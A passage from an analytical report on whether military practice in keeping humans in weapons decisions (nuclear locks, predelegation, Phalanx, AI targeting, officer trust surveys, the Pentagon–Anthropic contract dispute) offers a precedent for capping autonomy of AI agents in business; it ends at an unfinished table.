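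The stakes also limit the example. Almost any amount of checking is worthwhile when a missed error could start a nuclear war, but the same isn't true of a $40 refund. The paper also uses the incident to argue that people *should* keep control, whereas the military precedent applies only if organizations *will* keep it when doing so is expensive. The false alarm doesn't show whether they will, because checking the warning was a very small burden on the Air Force compared with acting on it.

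Another difficulty is that the paper describes full autonomy in two ways. Its text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Its five-level scale of agents, which starts with programs whose output has no effect on what happens next, describes the top level only as a model that creates and executes new code. Coding agents do that every day, so under the scale's description firms have already adopted what the paper says nobody should develop. Under the definition in the text, an ordinary coding agent is acceptable as long as it stays within the limits its developers set. A rule that used both wordings would let a software company choose the one it preferred.

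### The dispute among AI company leaders

In late November 2026, leaders of several large AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based partly on unnamed sources, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The report cited a February interview in which Amodei favored handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. It also mentioned his view that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

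Executives at other companies had been criticizing the idea without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

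Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, "and it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

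Amodei defends his position by distinguishing between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. In the post quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He sees letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish as different, and his view of those uses is mixed. Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than their rhetoric implies, and reports that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about gradually handing society's future to AI.

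Most of the decisions that an autonomy cap for firms would cover are tasks in Amodei's sense. Settling insurance claims, for example, is not governing, and none of these statements includes a promise to keep a person in that work. On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would apply to the machine's ability, not to what it may decide, so a company could accept them and still let its agents settle every claim.

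Amodei's remark about life-critical cases follows the reasoning of the insurer whose agent errs only 0.2 percent of the time, which is that requiring a person to decide does harm once a machine makes fewer mistakes. But Axios also reports his view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even if that leads to worse decisions. This view, from the head of a company, implies a positive value for *v*, the worth of having a person decide apart from the errors the person catches. If executives do hold this value, it is not unique to military officers.

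However, a company can say so without giving anything up. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei says his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Better evidence of commitment would be a product that requires human approval even though customers would pay to have that requirement removed. The same test applies to Anthropic. The company said that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of its code in September, but that figure doesn't show how much of the code a person checked.

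Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have already given up on the question and share a "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. People who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to bear the cost of limiting it. A single military limit that held under real pressure would be enough to show that handover is not inevitable everywhere, though it would not show that firms are likely to resist it.

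### The precedent as a drafting guide

An intermediate view is that the military precedent shows how to write a limit on automated decisions but not that firms will keep to it. Weapons doctrine draws on decades of thought about which decisions to reserve for humans, whom to hold responsible and when to allow exceptions. This is useful to someone drafting a rule for an insurer, whatever motives officers had for keeping humans in control.

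Such a rule might require a person to approve every refusal of a claim above $1,000, after spending at least five minutes with the customer's own documents. The agent could pay smaller claims by itself. A named executive would have to approve the system before the insurer uses it, and again whenever the model behind the agent changes. After a flood or another disaster, the same executive could suspend the rule for a week, in writing. The executive's approvals and power to suspend the rule have counterparts in Directive 3000.09, and the minimum decision time resembles ARI's proposal. The customer's documents would give the reviewer a second source, as the people who checked the 1980 warning had.

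Some military wording would work badly in commercial rules. The Pentagon wrote the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also interprets it. A firm that saved money on every unreviewed claim would have a strong reason to decide that the appropriate level was close to zero. A commercial cap therefore has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the firm has broken it.

Anyone who wants more from the precedent than a drafting guide needs answers to four questions of fact:

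1. **Did commanders' wish for control keep people in weapons decisions?** If law, public pressure or unreliable machines did most of the work, the contrast between officers and managers matters less, and similar forces might act on firms.
2. **Do armed forces keep people in control when speed rewards automation?** If they do, a cap can survive strong pressure. If they give way, the precedent is weak even for armies.
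3. **Do firms remove people from decisions when it saves money?** If many firms keep people where no law requires it, the commercial argument has overstated the incentive.
4. **Can outside rules keep people in place against commercial interest?** If they can, firms do not need to share the motives of officers. If firms usually evade such rules or get them repealed, a well-drafted cap will not last.

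## Did commanders' wish for control keep humans in weapons decisions?

An officer may refuse to hand a decision to a machine out of an expectation that the machine will fail, a wish for someone to answer for the result, or a desire to protect a skill and the standing that comes with it. An observer can't tell these motives apart until conditions change. A better machine should satisfy the officer who expected failure, and an officer worried about blame may relent if a superior accepts the blame. An officer protecting a profession has reason to resist even a perfect machine, because an aircraft that flies itself flawlessly no longer needs a pilot.

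The commercial argument depends on the assumption that commanders kept people in weapons decisions for reasons that managers lack. Managers also avoid machines they expect to fail, so an expectation of failure is not such a reason. To test the assumption, we need to know who wanted a person in each decision and why.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early dispute over locks for American nuclear weapons, both sides wanted a person to decide. They disagreed about which person.

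By about 1960, the United States had supplied nuclear bombs to allied squadrons in Europe. American inspectors at an airfield in West Germany found an armed plane ready to take off with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Weapons scientists proposed putting a coded switch, later called a permissive action link, inside each weapon so that nobody could detonate it without the right numbers.

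The armed services opposed the locks. One opponent was General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they cared more about readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted that locks were useful in certain places but worried about installing them too quickly.

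Civilians overruled the commanders. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President John F. Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those that American forces held. The papers on that order, *NSAM 160*, list possible aims for the locks. The technically easiest was to stop a single psychotic individual, and a harder one was to prevent unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" under high tension. The White House therefore counted American officers among the people a lock might have to restrain.

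State Department officials had similar worries. In a 1961 paper, summarized in *Atomic stockpiles memorandum* on the online archive The President and the Bomb, they criticized a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs. They feared that the military badly overestimated its authority over the custody and use of nuclear weapons. They liked the idea of a lock that the president could release remotely, but thought the technology was some years away.

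According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Stern, a government adviser studying the safety of nuclear forces, found that an enemy could destroy the top American command with a few weapons, so that no order to launch would go out. He also found that the military was not worried about this, because officers expected aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, to know that a war was on and to attack. This kind of command culture values the initiative of trusted officers more than approval from above. Someone who held this view could object to both a lock on nuclear weapons and an autonomous bomber, because each takes the decision away from the officer on the spot.

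*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) treats the history of nuclear weapons as a matter of civilian control over the military, and the dispute over locks fits that description. The dispute is weak evidence that officers preserved human control against automation, because automating the decision was not at issue. It better supports the claim that outsiders can impose a limit on an organization that does not want it.

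### How SAC came to accept a lock

The locks reached SAC's missiles slowly. In August 1963, the Department of Defense put off deciding whether to fit them to the Minuteman, a land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it.

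The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responds by citing a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. Blair also quotes a passage from SAC's own history for 1977 that matters more than the exact digits. It describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers and give it to crews only with a launch order. Before that, the crews already had what they needed to unlock the missiles.

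Blair writes that SAC had wanted for years to save money by employing fewer missile crews. A smaller force would have to work more frequent shifts, so the Air Force decided to let crew members nap on duty. (Crews had already been doing so, according to Blair, and the Air Force had ignored it.) Napping conflicted with the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons. SAC therefore introduced a real code to prevent unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept", according to the SAC history.

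A manager makes much the same trade by letting one claims reviewer do the work of two because new software blocks improper payments. The comparison has limits, because the sleeping crew member was a check on a colleague, not on a machine, and a launch still required human orders. SAC still relaxed a human safeguard and accepted a technical control in exchange. If Blair is right that it did so to cut its wage bill, the contrast between officers who value control and managers who count costs is overstated.

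### Authority given in advance

President Dwight Eisenhower worried more about delays in reaching him than about officers acting too freely. From the mid-1950s he gave senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice known as predelegation. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the once-secret instructions, which grew out of an authorization Eisenhower signed in May 1957.

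A commander's freedom to act depended on the target. Records that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, had already obtained show that commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire missiles at the United States, without consulting the president. After a Soviet attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a senior commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as the command's survival allowed. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and the president was out of reach, the head of SAC had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. Commanders overseas could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking them, but not against the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack.

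Eisenhower worked on the drafts himself. He said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. He also did not want them to pass the authority to subordinates without his specific approval. Kennedy tacitly kept the policy, and Lyndon Johnson approved nearly the same instructions in March 1964.

Civilians limited officers' freedom in the dispute over locks, but Eisenhower, a civilian president, expanded it for situations where delay was most dangerous. Those are also the situations in which the warship in the earlier example would be automated. He gave the authority to people, but no machine of the 1950s could have judged whether his conditions applied, so his choice is little evidence of what he would have done with a more capable machine. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence that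 his commanders would not exceed their instructions. A president with equal confidence in a machine might have written similar instructions for it. Eisenhower's instructions have the same form as the permissions a firm gives an AI agent. Both list the allowed actions, require consultation when there is time and forbid passing the authority on.

SAC also valued speed. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes excerpts from a SAC history of 1968, which suggest that a doctrine of firing on warning was "the best military answer" to submarine-launched missiles that could hit American silos. Under this doctrine, the president would still make the decision, but would have to make it before any enemy missile landed, with only a few minutes to question the sensor data. According to a 1975 RAND report in the same collection, Minuteman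 missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. SAC's support for launching on warning suggests that careful human judgment was not its planners' main concern.

The nuclear record therefore suggests that officers guarded their own freedom to act and that civilians set most of the limits. But civilian and military preferences are not always easy to separate, and a limit that a president approved may still be one that officers find acceptable. *Principals with Agency* (2022) examines two cases in which civilian leaders had credible sources of advice outside the military but still adopted the military's preferences, even though the president had at first wanted the opposite.

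### The Patriot and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre writes that humans were "in the loop" both times, but that automation contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked. After the second shootdown, the military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

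Commanders gave up the Patriot because they no longer trusted it after it killed pilots on their own side. Command culture isn't needed to explain this, since most companies would also shut down a machine that had killed three people. Commanders also lost little protection by giving it up, because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, although the Patriot also defended against missiles. The Army later went back to using the system, including its automatic mode. In terms of the decision rule, commanders had raised their estimate of the error rate *e*, which explains their behavior without assuming that they placed any value *v* on human decision-making as such.

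An older disaster suggests that commanders' wish for control may have had some influence. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy still left such decisions to crews, whereas the Army stood down an automated system after it misled people. A preference for human control would explain this difference, but so would the possibility that nobody in 1988 thought a machine could do the whole job.

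The Tomahawk anti-ship missile is weaker evidence than it first appears. The US Navy introduced it in the 1980s to sink Soviet ships far beyond the horizon. The missile flew for half an hour or more to the area where the crew expected the target, searched with its own radar and attacked what it found. By then the target might have moved and a merchant ship might have taken its place. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s.

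Officers had good reason to dislike a weapon that might sink the wrong ship. But by the time the Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk, the Soviet Union had collapsed, leaving few enemy fleets to attack at that distance, and the Navy had more use for Tomahawks that could hit targets on land. Any of these reasons could have been enough. The Navy has since fielded the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can find its assigned target among other ships with less outside help. So if the objection was about autonomy at all, it was probably that the earlier missile could not tell ships apart.

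### Drones and professional identity

A person already makes the decisions for a remotely operated drone, so troops' distrust of such drones does not show that they want a human to decide.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald on the people who coordinate drones with ground forces, including the controllers who direct air strikes near friendly troops. Schneider and Macdonald found that these people preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the findings.

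Accountability cannot easily explain this preference. The drone's pilot and the pilot overhead belong to the same armed forces and are subject to the same military law, so choosing one over the other does not change who can face a court-martial. A controller on the ground would not lose a job to a drone either. Most likely, controllers thought that a pilot in the air would perform better in a crisis, or they found that pilot's presence reassuring, which the article's title called the "warm fuzzy" problem. Both motives concern the pilot's location, since a human is involved in either case.

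Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that military organizations tend to be conservative about new capabilities, especially those that threaten existing cultures and missions. Pilots have more at stake because drones threaten theirs, even though a person is still involved in every decision to fire. Pilots who resist drones to protect their profession are not defending human authorization, and they might accept a highly automated weapon as long as someone flew the aircraft carrying it.

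Surgeons, engineers and claims specialists have professional identities, just as members of the armed forces do, but organizations differ in who runs them. Former pilots hold many of the highest posts in an air force, so the people whose work a machine might replace have a say in whether to buy one. Claims reviewers rarely run insurance companies. Law firms owned by their partners and hospitals with powerful senior doctors are more like air forces. If professional identity kept people in weapons decisions, the military precedent should apply best to firms run by members of the threatened profession.

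### Why the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09

The 2012 directive came largely from a civilian office rather than from military commanders. Scharre, who led the working group, was then an official in the office of the secretary of defense, and the deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, signed it on November 21, 2012.

The directive's stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack something its users did not intend. Its definition of failure covers enemy jamming, cyberattacks, software errors and operator mistakes. Scharre still reasons this way, writing in his CNAS essay that militaries will need rules for AI "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical", but because they will want their weapons to work as intended. He wrote that more than thirteen years after the directive, so it is only indirect evidence of what the drafters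 thought in 2012, but it is consistent with the directive's text.

Critics of autonomous weapons suggest instead that the Pentagon was responding to public alarm. Academics had been warning about these weapons for several years, and the drafters may have wanted to show that the department had the issue under control. A Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban can't have prompted the directive, because it was published on November 19, 2012, two days before Carter signed, and no department writes and clears such a policy in two days.

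The directive's review process also helped officers who wanted autonomous weapons, because a program manager who had assumed that such a weapon was forbidden now knew which officials to ask. Such a rule restrains some projects and makes others possible, so it isn't simply a victory for people who wanted humans in control.

Of the values that make up command culture, then, the directive gives most support to predictability, which firms have their own reasons to want.

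### What officers say they trust

Surveys can separate motives that are hard to tell apart in historical cases, because the researcher decides what to vary. In October 2023 Lushenko, who now teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. He received nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

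| Feature in the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared by human and machine | 0.68 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Highest precision offered | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Regulation by the United States | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

The scenarios varied autonomy separately from precision and deaths. On average, officers trusted a fully autonomous system less than one under shared control, even when its stated precision and death toll were no worse. This is the best evidence that officers give human control a positive *v*, a value beyond the errors a person would catch. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the officers believed the descriptions. An officer who suspects that autonomous systems fail in ways their specifications leave out would give the same answers without valuing control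 for its own sake.

The preference was also fairly small. A gap of 0.09 is about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, and even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint. Moving from the lowest to the highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31, more than three times as much. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, which suggests they did not simply want as much control as possible.

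In written comments, two officers took different views of accountability. One wanted precision above 95 percent for "strike systems without a human to hold accountable", treating enough accuracy as a substitute for an accountable person. Another wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", with no exception for a very accurate system. The first officer might eventually approve a machine that acts alone, as a manager would, but the commercial argument is about officers like the second.

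The officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated, with no significant difference between American and international regulators. Those who thought Congress should approve military uses of AI also trusted it more, by 0.14, although this result is statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, some officers who worry about accountability are worried about carrying the blame alone, and a law that spread the blame could make them more willing to use AI. Professional pride would be a poor explanation for these results, since an officer protecting the profession has little reason to welcome more outside supervision.

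Officers' trust did not depend on whether China or Russia also used the technology. Competition could still affect their behavior, because an officer may use a weapon they distrust if the enemy has one. The survey asked about trust in an imagined war, without the fatigue and fear of a real one. It also used a convenience sample, which Lushenko warns does not represent the Army or the Navy as a whole.

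### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares college students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

These cadets may acquire a wish for control as they rise, if it comes from decades of responsibility for other people's lives, but if it belongs to an older generation, it will leave the armed forces as that generation retires. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. Still, the cadets' answers give some reason to doubt the commercial argument's premise that command culture is a lasting difference between armies and firms.

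People's stated trust in a machine may not match how they use its advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. One of the researchers, Michael Horowitz, is the former Pentagon official who had explained the scope of the 2023 directive. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

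For comparison, they used 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the results with an AI adviser were as follows:

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
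| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

After adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public. They suggest that West Point's training may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The comparison is imperfect because the public took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used an AI chatbot, and because the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent.

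The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether they thought the adviser was an AI system or a human made no significant difference. They seem to have cared more about the quality of the advice than about its source. Cadets and civilians also rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, so military culture does not seem to explain the cadets' reluctance to follow a machine. Some participants may have rejected the advice only because they were confident in their first answer.

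Participants made the final decision every time, so the experiment could not show whether cadets would mind losing it. The results are more informative about *k*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. If training explains the cadets' results, a human check is more likely to catch an error in the armed forces than in a firm where an untrained clerk approves decisions. But an insurer could also train its reviewers, and perhaps halve the number of wrong recommendations they accept, without a command culture.

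### Unreliable machines, law and inertia

The officers' preference for human control was modest, so other factors probably did much to keep humans in weapons decisions. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds under conditions that war seldom provides, which could explain why humans stayed involved even if officers had no preference for it. A company can collect large amounts of representative data, give its system many chances to learn, and rely on courts and shared standards to keep its environment stable. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy tries to make the data misleading.

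His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published his objections in 1985. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before then. Other military software became reliable because programmers fixed it while it was in use, even flying to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

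Lindsay also argues from economics that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of what prediction depends on, above all good data and human judgment about what to aim for. A firm can fully automate a decision if it can state the rule in advance and has plenty of data for recognizing when the rule applies. Ride-sharing companies, for instance, automated routes and billing but still needed drivers to handle crowded streets.

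This explanation accounts well for where armed forces did automate. Stopping an incoming missile is a narrow, well-defined problem, and the Navy let Phalanx fire without waiting for approval. People kept a larger role in choosing targets in a city, which is a broader problem and harder to define. Culture alone would not predict this difference, since the same navy, with the same officers, did both. The need for speed might also explain it, because incoming missiles leave the least time to think.

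If Lindsay is right, the military precedent is weak for firms because armed forces kept people where automation worked badly, and so gave up little by doing so. Critics of the precedent usually give a different reason. An insurer with 100,000 similar claims a year can expect automation to work well, because it has the data and stability that war lacks. Its hardest claims may still resemble war, since they have few precedents and the customer is sometimes trying to deceive the system. Lindsay was writing in 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. Better systems may need fewer examples of each situation. If so, part of the military's reason for keeping people is already disappearing, although these systems still cannot obtain data that an enemy has hidden.

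The unreliability of machines cannot explain the dispute over nuclear locks, which was about which human should decide. It also leaves open why officers in Lushenko's survey rated autonomous systems lower than other systems with the same stated precision, unless the officers distrusted the precision figures.

Law may also have kept humans in weapons decisions, but its influence is hard to separate from that of culture. The aims listed for the nuclear locks included meeting legal and political requirements for American control. Officers also train to follow the law of war, and by the time they reach a war college, that legal duty may feel like a personal value. A researcher who then finds that officers care about accountability is partly measuring what the law has taught them. This suggests that regulating firms could produce some of the motives that managers lack, according to the commercial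 argument. However, it would take years of training and enforcement, and firms can replace their managers much faster than an army can replace its colonels.

In March 2026 Scharre argued that the real obstacles to military AI are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and "military cultures that resist uncomfortable change", and that it is a fallacy to blame policies or ethical worries. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, so he has a reason to describe caution as an obstacle. But if he is right, some people remained in weapons decisions mainly because they already had that role and the military was slow to change.

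This kind of inertia differs from a wish for control. It would slow a new rule requiring human approval just as it slows a new machine. It also weakens when leaders push hard enough, which Scharre thinks the Pentagon's current leaders are willing to do. Large firms have plenty of inertia too, and many keep approval steps that nobody has got around to removing.

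## Do armed forces keep humans in control when speed rewards automation?

Inertia keeps a person involved in a decision only until waiting for that person becomes dangerous. On a warship under missile attack, waiting becomes dangerous within seconds, and navies stopped requiring human approval for each shot in that situation decades ago.

### Phalanx and Aegis

A missile that skims the waves just below the speed of sound comes over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometers away, about 80 seconds before it hits. Phalanx, the last line of defense, can hit it only in the final mile or two, when five to ten seconds remain. A sailor who had to read the screen, decide and press a button would use up most of that time. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links radars to interceptor missiles with a much longer range. Its crew can approve each launch, or set conditions in advance,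 such as a contact's speed, height and course, and let the system fire when they are met unless someone stops it.

Commanders could accept this partly because they still choose when to switch the automatic mode on, and can leave it off in a crowded port. Directive 3000.09 accepts that kind of choice as human judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The targets also made automation easier to accept, since very little except a missile flies at a warship that low and that fast.

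Personal answerability also pushed officers toward automation. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and the Navy relieved the captain. Officers answer for hesitating too, so answerability does not always favor keeping people in decisions, as the commercial argument assumes it does. The opposite mistake did less harm in 1991, when the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar decoys from the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship. Nobody died, and the Navy kept the gun in service.

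The Pentagon lets supervised defenses skip its senior review only if they target materiel alone. This restriction hardly limits a destroyer's defenses, because the fastest threats to the ship are missiles. It is harder to keep on land, where the targets are soldiers and the vehicles they ride in.

### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine rely on small attack drones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers near the target cut the radio link between drone and pilot, and hills and buildings block it when the drone drops low for its final approach, so pilots often lose the video in the last few hundred meters.

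The best-documented remedy for a lost link between pilot and drone is software that finishes the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks onto its image, and the drone steers itself into the vehicle even if the link fails. Several companies sell such modules, and Ukrainian units have used them in combat. A person still chooses the target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, like a homing missile. However, the pilot loses the chance to break off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

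The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites activists who say armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because video of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and a single model of drone may allow both, depending on a setting. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers, and an army accused of an unlawful strike may want to deny it.

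Jamming has also led armies to adopt a remedy that keeps the pilot. Since 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian forces have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which carries the video and can't be jammed. The reel's weight reduces the drone's range or explosive load, and the fiber can snag. Two armies under extreme pressure have accepted these drawbacks to keep a person steering until impact. They may have done so because a pilot is better at spotting a camouflaged vehicle than any software cheap enough to lose with the drone, not because they value human control for its own sake. If they drop the fiber once the software is as good, that will show they kept the pilot for accuracy.

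### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

In Iran, the pressure to automate came more from the number of targets than from jamming. US forces used Maven there to sort data and recommend operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military acknowledged using the tools and maintained that humans make the final decisions.

That statement covers who approves a strike, but not how carefully. Suppose a headquarters has ten officers who each spend 12 hours a day checking targets that an AI system recommends (the figures are invented). If the system recommends 1,000 targets a day, the officers can spend about seven minutes on each. If it recommends 10,000, they have 43 seconds. The statement is true in both cases because an officer still approves every strike. But in 43 seconds an officer can do little more than confirm that the file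 is complete and the coordinates match. Finding out whether someone has turned a barracks into a clinic since the last satellite picture takes longer and requires a source other than the system's own summary.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The report links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on an Iranian school, which had raised concerns about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The strike alone doesn't prove that a machine chose the target or that an officer approved it without checking, because an outdated map can mislead even a careful officer.

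Armed forces could measure how much judgment officers still exercise by recording how long they spend on each recommendation and how many they reject. Planting false targets would help show whether a low rejection rate came from a good system or from inattentive officers. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images.

If judgment did weaken in the Iran war, it could have happened without a commander's order, because a headquarters accepted more recommendations without adding officers. This lowers *k* in the decision rule, the chance that the reviewer catches an error. An autonomy cap that counts signatures would not detect the change, because a reviewer would still be signing.

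### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most public conflict of 2026 over autonomous weapons was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same maximum value.

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how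 the department used the model. The department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons.

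The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the dispute began differently, when Anthropic asked how the department was using Claude and officials began to fear that the company would object to some missions. Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. By the court's dates, the department had made its demand months earlier, so that operation cannot have started the dispute, though it may have made it worse.

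Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

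Amodei refused in public on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to make the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. By February 28, American destroyers were firing Tomahawks in the campaign against Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court.

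Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
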